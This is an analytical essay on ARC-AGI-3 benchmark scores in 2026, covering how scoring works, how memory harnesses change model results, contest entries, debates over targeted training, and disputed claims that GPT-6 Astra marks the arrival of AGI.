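The replay of dc22 helps to explain why the scores then rose so fast. A model can't skip a level it doesn't understand, so one failure also costs it all the later levels, which carry more weight. Suppose a game has seven levels, an agent has the same chance *p* of working out each one, and it plays at human pace whenever it succeeds. Its expected score is:

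$$\frac{1}{28}\sum_{l=1}^{7} l\,p^{\,l}$$

The 28 is the sum of the weights from 1 to 7.

| Chance of working out each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 78% |

These chances are invented, and real levels get harder as the game goes on, but the resulting scores resemble those of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. An agent that went from solving half of the levels it reached to solving nine-tenths of them would have improved a lot, though far less than a reader would guess from seeing its score rise from 7% to 60%.

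The assumption of human pace is fairly realistic for the newest models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions than people even after understanding it. Much of the rise in 2026 therefore came from understanding more levels. The squaring in the score would have mattered more if the rise had come mainly from wasting fewer moves on levels the models could already finish.

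### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's notes show what understanding a level can look like. In s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate mechanisms or change their length. One of Astra's notes, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists the cell to click for each operation and identifies mechanisms by their colour numbers. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan.

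ARC Prize calls such notes a compact symbolic model of the game. They list the objects, the rules and the order of the actions in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. Opus 4.7 lacked such a description in cd82, where it observed both of the actions it needed but never turned them into a plan. Precise notes are especially valuable in the Standard harness, because a model that forgets a control's location has to find it again.

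ARC Prize chose these examples for their clarity, and it had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. To find out how much the shorthand contributes to Astra's score, testers could make it write its notes in ordinary sentences and compare the scores.

Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter, where its hidden reasoning carries over between turns. In that run, at maximum effort, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures don't apply to the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and failed to finish many levels.

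In the harness that Fox and colleagues built, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its model of a game as code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for the combat rules and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

Older models could do something similar if the harness made them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. In ARC Prize's own test on those games, Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9%.

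The comparison favors Schema, which used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun any game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better result. Even so, it suggests that the models of early summer could already work out most of the public games when forced to state their rules and check them. Part of the improvement by September may have come from Astra doing this without being forced.

### Systems built for the contest

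Separate teams have been building programs specifically for ARC-AGI-3 since before its launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* ran for a month in summer 2025 and used three private games. StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of the AI company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%, completing 18 levels. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% and completed 13.

StochasticGoose contained no language model. It used a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the screen, and it searched only among those. This saved many actions in games with clicking, where the player could click on any of 4,096 cells and most clicks might do nothing. But the program had no way to identify the goal, so it still needed very many actions. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, Smit described how the method's performance fell sharply once ARC Prize began scoring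 action efficiency.

By the 2026 contest, Tufa Labs had switched to a language model. Its entry, The Duck, won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, which covered work up to June 30. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to work offline on the contest's hardware. The model writes a few lines of Python, runs them, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It chooses whether to view the board as a picture, view it as a typed grid or zoom in on one region. When the prompt fills up, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

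The team found that handmade tools hurt the model's play and that letting it improvise worked better. The team credited its progress to better base models and the use of images. Similarly, the third-place entry had one component that proposed several actions and another that chose between them, but its best run had both turned off. The second-place entry, Reki, however, kept some handwritten rules, such as one that stops the model from clicking on a type of object that never responds.

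Tufa Labs also won the final, with 72.56% on the fully private games. The Duck is the best guide to the team's approach, although the system may have changed a lot between June and the final. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

Frieder describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The final ranking is separate, so this score doesn't mean that the entry beat Tufa's. The entry's agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain when the model's prompt has to be cleared. The model, a version of Qwen with 176 billion weights, had to be compressed heavily to fit on a single graphics processor for nine hours of play.

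Both entries rely heavily on a general language model, but their scores are not zero-shot results for that model. The teams knew what kind of game was coming and spent months adapting their software to it. They could also train on games, and one of the submissions Frieder describes loads weights trained by reinforcement learning after six hours of play. None of the training used the test games. A contest score therefore measures how well a team can prepare a system for unfamiliar games of a known type. The rise from 12.58% to 72.56% is also an imperfect measure of progress, because the preview had only three games.

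### What caused the rise?

Better memory is the easiest explanation to test, because testers can change the memory without changing the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compact long histories.

But changes to the harness's memory can't explain the rise in the Standard scores, because every model from June onwards had the same memory. Models also improved when they had good memory. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private games with a setup much like the one that gave Sol 38.3% on the public ones. Within the Standard harness, models may have become better at using their memory, as Astra's notes suggest, but that would be an improvement in the models themselves.

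Longer thinking at each turn explains only part of the improvement. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness, more than Opus 5 did at High. Switching reasoning off may not stop Astra from reasoning altogether, since it can work through a problem in its visible notes. That might also be why it scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort (17.5%).

So the models themselves got better. They may have become better at unfamiliar games because they improved in general, or developers may have trained them on large numbers of similar games.

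The results rule out the simplest version of the first explanation, that one general reasoning ability raises every score together. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% against 90.4%), but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore do well on static puzzles without whatever raised the leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

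This pattern would fit targeted training, and ARC Prize's games show developers clearly what to train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, calls targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible explanations, and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. But a large jump on ARC-AGI-3 with smaller ones elsewhere is weak evidence of targeted training, because a moderate improvement in understanding each level would also produce a large jump.

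Training on long tasks in general, such as programming and using a computer, would explain the pattern equally well. An agent that debugs software also has to form a theory, test it, and drop it when the evidence goes against it. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed at these steps. Tests outside ARC-AGI-3 give this explanation some support. Between July and October, leading models also began to benefit from practice in Epoch AI's board-game test, and developers are unlikely to have trained models specifically for such an obscure game.

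Models are unlikely to have memorised solutions, because the semi-private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. Accidental exposure is also a poor explanation, since descriptions and replays of the public games have been publicly available online since March, yet Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42% in October. But a developer could still have generated thousands of new games and trained a model to discover their rules. On the older puzzles, Gemini used a colour code that had not been explained to it, which at least showed that it knew the format. No similar evidence appears to have come out for ARC-AGI-3.

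General improvement and practice on similar games probably both contributed, but published scores can't show how much each did. As with the static puzzles, a developer could find out by training a model without such games. Outsiders would have to test models on new games that share little with ARC-AGI-3's format, such as games without a grid or levels. If Fable 5.2 beat Opus 4.7 by a similar margin on those, practice on ARC-like games probably wouldn't explain most of the gain.

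## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the software around it?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness. In OpenAI's own version, which had two memory settings switched on, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. Both tests used the same weights and games, so the software around the model probably explains nearly all of the 25-point difference.

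### What the model can see at turn 50

The official harness removed information from Sol's context in two ways. It discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action, keeping its past moves and the brief notes written with them, but not the plans behind the moves. It also used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

A grid in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, about 42 grids fit within the limit, so by turn 50 the model has lost at least the first eight. It loses more if it writes long notes or if its moves trigger animations. The early turns matter because later levels build on them.

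OpenAI's version kept the hidden reasoning from turn to turn and replaced truncation with compaction. In the game ls20, where stepping on a plus sign changes a shape, the prompts at turn 50 might differ like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the game | Official harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 8, when the player discovers what the plus does | Gone, unless a later note repeats the discovery | A summary, such as "each step on the plus turns the large shape" |
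| Turns 9 to 49 | Grids, moves and brief notes | A summary of the older turns, then the recent ones in full with the reasoning behind each move |
| Turn 50 | The new grid | The new grid |
| What the model has to do before it moves | Work out the game again from the grids and notes | Compare the new grid with its plan |

OpenAI found that once Sol had access to its earlier reasoning, it spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies. A nearly full prompt can slightly impair performance, and compaction keeps the prompt from staying nearly full. In one game where no leading model had passed the second level on the official leaderboard, Sol finished all six levels.

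The 38.3% combines both settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with better memory, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the same games.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize made a similar comparison on the semi-private games with a stronger model. It ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and compacts long histories.

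| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

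The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best run in each harness. At the same reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at max effort to 80 at low effort.

Reasoning effort matters much less in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. All six Provider Adapter scores lie within about three points of one another, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% could easily be chance. In the Standard harness, the scores are spread over 45 points. A model that has to reconstruct its situation at every turn probably benefits more from extra reasoning than one that remembers it.

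The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved in both harnesses. That figure excludes the games that Astra could solve only with better memory.

In the bottom row of the table, where reasoning was switched off, the adapter still raised Astra's score by more than 60 points. If that setting really does stop the model from reasoning, the adapter had little hidden reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from keeping more of the game's history. OpenAI gave more weight to the lost reasoning when it explained Sol's low score. ARC Prize could separate the two causes by running Astra with the full history but no hidden reasoning, and then with hidden reasoning but a truncated history.

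Other models from the autumn also scored much higher with the adapter. The Standard scores here, and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini, come from press coverage of ARC Prize's December results. Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's score table, which doesn't list the harness, but it is so far above Fable's Standard score that it almost certainly came from the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
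|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points in the Standard harness and trails it by two in the adapter. In the adapter, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly rank them. In the Standard harness, a model's score depends partly on how well it writes notes to itself, and Fable may be better at that. Writing good notes is useful for an agent, but it is a different skill from working out an unfamiliar game.

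### Why there is no fixed percentage

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. The Next Web responded with a headline attributing the score to a harness, not the model. That is an overcorrection, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with a very similar harness.

The model and the harness each add more to the score when the other is better, so neither has a fixed share of it. Going from Sol in the official harness (13.3%) to Astra in the adapter (99.9%) raises the score by about 87 points. If the model changes first, the score rises to 62.7%, and the harness then adds 37 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 25 points, and the model adds the other 62. The harness therefore accounts for either 43% or 29% of the gain, depending on the order. These figures are rough because Sol's scores come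 from the public games and Astra's from the semi-private ones.

The software's effect on a score is easier to measure for one harness, one model and one set of games. In such comparisons, memory alone changes the score by 16 to 80 points, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

### Harnesses with code and tools

Retained reasoning and compaction only help a model remember. Other harnesses also let the model write programs that can find objects in the grid, test a theory against past turns, or search for a route.

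Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results varied widely by game. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

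The foundation drew two conclusions from this. The first was that the text format of the games does not hold models back, since Opus 4.6 could nearly solve tr87 when it had the right strategy. This argument is only partly convincing. ARC Prize likens the Duke harness to The Duck, the contest entry in which a model plays by writing and running Python. If a program finds the shapes in the grid, the model doesn't have to recognise them in thousands of characters of text. The result shows that the text contains enough information, but Opus 4.6 may have needed code to read it.

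The second conclusion was that specially engineered harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but don't carry over to others. The failure on bp35 fits this, but tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with either. If they had never seen it, the Duke harness carried over very well to at least one new game. Together, the two results suggest that the harness removed an obstacle in tr87 but not a different one in bp35.

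Memory and tools don't guarantee a good score. A version of the OpenClaw harness with both scored 5.2% in May 2026 and cost $2,912, according to an entry in ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

By August, Claude Opus 5 running in NVIDIA's agent harness, AVO, had passed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100% (NVIDIA, 2026). AVO's main agent has tools and persistent memory, and it inspects its situation, plans, acts and evaluates the result. A separate supervisor watches overall progress and can step in when the agent gets stuck.

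NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. AVO explored over 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions, the best of which was up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. This is decent evidence that the core of the system was not designed for puzzle games.

### A 30% baseline from different games

NVIDIA describes the result as lifting Opus 5 from a "30% model baseline" to 100%. The 30% matches the model's official score of 30.16%, which comes from the 55 semi-private games. AVO played the 25 public games, so the two scores differ in the games played as well as the harness.

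In ARC Prize's own harness, other models have scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%. Opus 5 would therefore probably have scored more than 30% on the public games without AVO, so the true gain from AVO is probably less than 70 points, though it could still be very large.

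In its April paper, ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but according to its testing policy as it stood in November, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The scores of Sol and Opus 4.8 are consistent with the paper's description. The order could be different for systems that solve nearly every game, but ARC Prize has not explained the change.

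The same mistake appears in news coverage of OpenAI's experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, although Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. In the spring, people online made a similar comparison with Agentica, a harness from the company Symbolica, which ran Opus 4.6 on the public games.

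Public scores would deserve less weight even if both sets were equally hard. A developer can watch an agent fail on a public game and keep changing the harness until the agent succeeds. This can inflate the score even without cheating, because the developer decides what to keep based on results from those same 25 games. ARC Prize's program that replays human games is the extreme case, since it would be useless on any other game.

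Before ARC Prize verifies an outside system, it tests the system on the semi-private games and expects the score to be within 15 points of the public score. A harness that scores 100% on the public set would therefore need at least 85% on games its designers have never seen.

### How ARC Prize changed its rules

ARC Prize has worried about harnesses since the preview contest of summer 2025. The contest was open to any kind of agent, but ARC Prize reserved the right not to run an agent on the private games if it seemed too closely fitted to the public ones.

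When the full benchmark launched in March 2026, the rule for companies' models was stricter. The official leaderboard would use only a very simple harness, with the same short prompt for every model and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a system built for the test. The foundation compared these conditions to those of a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of the games. It argued that a future AGI would not need outside help designed for each new task.

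Harness developers got a separate community leaderboard for self-reported scores. The paper introduced it for results from domain-specific harnesses, but by May the leaderboard's rules required submissions to be general purpose and reproducible.

Even the simplest harness involves decisions that affect the score, as the change of prompt in June showed. The new prompt invites models to write notes, which created a small risk of playing the wrong action. According to ARC Prize's *benchmarking agent*, the harness accepts ordinary text that contains the name of an action. If a reply mentions several actions, the last one counts, according to ARC Prize's note on the new prompt. A model that chooses ACTION1 and then adds a note about what ACTION4 does could therefore play ACTION4 by accident.

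At the end of July, OpenAI published its results for Sol and argued that testers should use settings that match real use of its models. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning. OpenAI said this was not the first low public score caused by a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

In a reply reported by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if the company offered them to every user and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

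In September, ARC Prize decided to publish two kinds of results. The Standard harness tests all models through the same interface, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with the memory features its developer designed for it. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both, and the testing policy requires a label on each result. Tools such as code execution remain off by default.

### Is one harness for everyone fairer?

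ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes comparisons fair because it tests every model under identical conditions. If each company uses its own software, nobody can tell whether the top score comes from a better model or better engineering. A minimal interface is also easier to inspect, whereas the adapter relies on hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

Identical conditions can still suit some models better than others. If the harness deletes hidden reasoning, a model trained to keep its thoughts there loses nearly all of them, while a model that habitually writes its thoughts in its visible output loses little. In July, there was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

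The human comparison favours OpenAI's side of the argument. People who played the games remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. They would probably have done terribly if their thoughts had vanished after every key press, leaving only a few written notes. The adapter's conditions seem closer to the ones people had, which matters if the aim is to measure the gap between models and people.

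Models and people don't play under the same conditions. A model in the adapter can look back at exact records of recent grids, which no person can remember cell by cell. ARC Prize cautions against comparing people with Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where the model could run code, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. That is a good reason to treat coding tools separately, but the notes that models write in the Standard harness are also a kind of scratch pad, so that setup doesn't match the human one either.

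The adapter score is the better guide to what a product can do, because people who use Codex don't delete its memory after every action. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models perform with little support. Neither score measures the model alone, since a language model can't play a game without a harness.

### Where does memory end and strategy begin?

Chollet's rule distinguishes help that any task could use from help designed for these games. Extreme cases are easy to classify: compaction works just as well for a long programming task as for a puzzle, while a list of the right moves in ls20 is useless anywhere else. SnakeBench's prompt would also count as specific help, because it spells out the rules and which way each coordinate runs.

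Most of the successful harnesses fall in between. NVIDIA kept AVO's core when it moved from kernels to games, but changed the tools and how the system evaluates its progress. Whether those parts contain a strategy depends on their details. A tool that returns the current grid is just an interface, but one that lists every object and marks those that moved does some of the analysis the model would otherwise have to do.

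Frieder's contest entry is a harder case. It runs on Codex, a general coding agent, and its saved files serve as memory that any long task could use. But the agent also follows a procedure for testing guesses about the rules and recording the results. The procedure isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3, since scientists and programmers work in much the same way, but it gives the model a method for exploring, and exploring is one of the abilities the benchmark is supposed to test.

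Schema, which made models write the rules of each game as a program and check it against past turns, raises the same problem. The harness contains no facts about any particular game, but it makes the model do something that many models failed to do on their own in the spring. Under Chollet's rule, whether such a harness is acceptable would depend on who built it and why. It might well be acceptable if a company had developed the same procedure for debugging software and offered it to every customer.

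The rule therefore depends as much on where a harness comes from as on what it does. This is a reasonable way to stop companies from designing settings to win a benchmark, but the boundary will still move. ARC Prize expected this from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside companies' products, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Compaction seems to be taking a similar path. In 2025, people who streamed models playing Pokémon had to add programs that summarised the history, and by 2026 OpenAI offered this as a setting.

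A more direct check is to try a harness that works on ARC-AGI-3 on a different task, with as few changes as possible. There is some evidence of this kind for the searchable log in PRO-LONG, designed by Fox and colleagues, which improved agents' scores in NetHack, a game very different from ARC Prize's puzzles. Removing one part of a harness at a time would also help show which parts matter, because a system may owe most of its score to a general memory and very little to its special rules, or the reverse. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the entry's score, which came from many choices in how the system was designed, trained and run.

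The distinction between model and harness is weakest when testers can't see inside the system. ARC Prize worries about developers preparing for its games by putting strategies into the harness or by training a model on large numbers of similar games. Anyone can read a strategy in the harness's code and object to it, but a strategy learned in training is stored in the weights, so the model appears to have worked it out for itself. A strict rule about harnesses could even reward companies for moving the same strategy from the harness into the weights. One of the submissions in Frieder's entry switches to specially trained weights without changing its harness, which makes the extra preparation unusually easy to see. With a commercial model, only the company knows whether the model received similar preparation before the test.

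## What do high and low scores show about general capability?

People often treat a score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence about much more than puzzle games. Inferring general capability from a high score requires assuming that the games were new to the model, that a model can pass them only with the ability the designers wanted to measure, and that this ability carries over to other tasks. Novelty matters less for a low score, because failing at a familiar game would be even worse. But a low score shows a general weakness only if the model failed because it lacks the ability, rather than because, for example, the harness deleted its reasoning, and if the ability matters outside the games.

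Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a general learner, meaning that it can learn unfamiliar tasks about as well as people can. How much a result should change this estimate depends on how likely the result was for a general learner and for any other model. With invented numbers:

| Result | Chance for a general learner | Chance for any other model | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
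| Pass, with games new to the model | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| Pass, after practice on similar games | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Fail, with normal memory | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| Fail, in a harness that deletes reasoning | 50% | 95% | 12% |

In the first row, the result multiplies the starting odds of 20 to 80 by 95/5, which gives 380 to 80, or a probability of 83%. A pass loses most of its value as evidence if a model without general ability can pass after practice, and a fail loses much of its value if a general learner could easily fail too.

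### Near-zero scores in March 2026

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to weak exploration, poor planning under uncertainty, failure to revise wrong ideas, and weaker reasoning. The paper's broader explanation is that reasoning models do well in fields that their training covered thoroughly and where a program can check the answers, such as coding, but adapt badly to anything else. According to the paper, this is a key reason they fall short of AGI.

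Some people objected that the low scores were caused by the bare prompt and the lack of a harness. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that ordinary people need no special help with these games, so a general intelligence shouldn't either. In his view, either AGI is possible, in which case an AGI will eventually solve the games, or AI is just an automation tool that will always need people to set it up for each new task. These two options leave out the possibility that the models already had some of the ability and the test conditions hid it.

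For the models of that spring, though, ARC Prize's interpretation is fairly well supported. Companies had trained them when only a few preview games were public, so the test games were about as unfamiliar as possible. The replays are better evidence than the scores. In them, ARC Prize found models that identified what an action did but never inferred the general rule, or that mistook the game for a familiar one. Those are failures of the ability the designers wanted to measure. The assumption that a model without this ability will also do badly at other new and difficult tasks is more doubtful.

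### Good at research mathematics, bad at simple games

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest counterexample to that assumption. OpenAI reported that it scored 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the ARC-AGI-3 score was both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and that refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős was easy for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

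A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to what else a language model can do. Sol's results show that a model can be far worse than an ordinary person at learning a small game and far better at mathematics. In people, these abilities go together. Almost any research mathematician could work out the first level of ls20 within minutes, so a person who couldn't would be very unlikely to solve open problems in mathematics, but the same inference fails for language models.

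The contrast is consistent with ARC Prize's narrower claim. The foundation's definition of AGI requires learning any human skill as efficiently as people do, so a system that can't learn simple games efficiently doesn't meet it, however good it is at mathematics. Sol's results also fit the foundation's explanation, since a great deal of mathematics has been written down and computers can check many of its proofs. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that AI would automate parts of science, and it cites a new result in quantum physics from an AI system.

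That explanation is hard to test, however, because its supporters can attribute any success to good training coverage and any failure to poor coverage unless someone measures the coverage first. An open problem has no published solution for a model to learn, so "coverage" must mean knowing the field's methods. A model that combines known methods to prove something new is already generalising to some degree.

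The contrast was also partly due to the harness. A mathematics problem is usually given in full in one prompt, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted Sol's reasoning between moves, and better memory nearly tripled its score on the public games. Less than two months after Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so a low score is also weak evidence of how long a weakness will last.

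### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that when people look back and ask when AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model." He added that he personally thought "we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI.

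ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major milestone. In a quote in OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize wrote in its own post that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and pointed to its statement at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

The two organisations also mean different things by AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzle games provide little evidence of whether a system meets that definition. A broad test of real work would be the most relevant evidence, but OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations, according to EconoTimes' October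 2026 article on Astra's scores. OpenAI did publish scores on other professional tests, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, but without a human score for comparison.

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, and the choice of harness matters for it. ARC Prize wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% doesn't meet that condition. But the human testers kept their memory between moves, so it seems unfair to deny that a model is AGI because of its Standard score alone.

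Independent experts were mostly sceptical. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, how efficiently a system adapts, and that there may never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues nobody can say whether Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition. In her view, OpenAI's charter also contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on what a society chooses to reward.

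Johnson's criticism applies more to the charter than to ARC Prize's definition, which testers can check one skill at a time. But they could never check every skill a human can acquire, so any claim to have reached AGI by that definition would go beyond the evidence.

On the other side, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but his opinion is not independent because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, suggesting that Astra might begin an era as the first smartphone did, without every feature of later phones. If so, Brockman was predicting how historians will see 2026, which no benchmark can confirm now.

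### Does the "residual gap" move the goalposts?

ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It looks for tasks that ordinary people can do and the best models can't. When models catch up on one kind of task, the foundation looks for another, so the tasks that define the gap change as models improve.

This makes passing each benchmark necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A system that can learn anything people can learn must be able to learn games that ordinary people can learn. But a system could learn every game in the set and still be unable to learn something else that people can. ARC Prize gives reasons to expect this. Unlike much of real life, the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

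Critics can object that the foundation will never accept any result as AGI, because it can always build another test. The foundation's record and the benchmark's name both make this objection understandable. After o3 scored high on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet called the model a big milestone on the way to AGI but said it still failed a fair number of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the name "ARC-AGI" gives the impression that solving the puzzles amounts to AGI.

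Mitchell also quotes Chollet's denial that the benchmark is "an acid test for AGI". The foundation announced its position on ARC-AGI-3 before any model came close to passing, so it did not adopt that position in response to a high score. In his December 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

That is a real criterion, but it is awkward to apply because the result depends on how hard people look for such tasks and which ones count. Walsh told *Information Age* that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If physical tasks count, he is probably right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra never got any laundry into the washing machine in Artificial Analysis's humanoid simulation. His claim is harder to judge if only tasks on a screen count.

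### Right answers from the wrong rules

A high score is also misleading if a model can get it without the intended ability. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Mitchell's group, tested for this on static puzzles. It used the 480 tasks of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1 in which each task focuses on one idea, such as "inside and outside". Three models had to give both the answer and the rule they had found. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

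In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed collecting the least common colours and taking the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule gave the right answer only because of how the designers happened to number the colours.

These are the results when the models saw the puzzles as text and could use Python:

| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
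|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 got slightly more answers right than people did, but it relied on unintended rules more often. The size of that second difference is uncertain because about 19% of the people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. People saw pictures without code numbers, so they couldn't have used Claude's shortcut.

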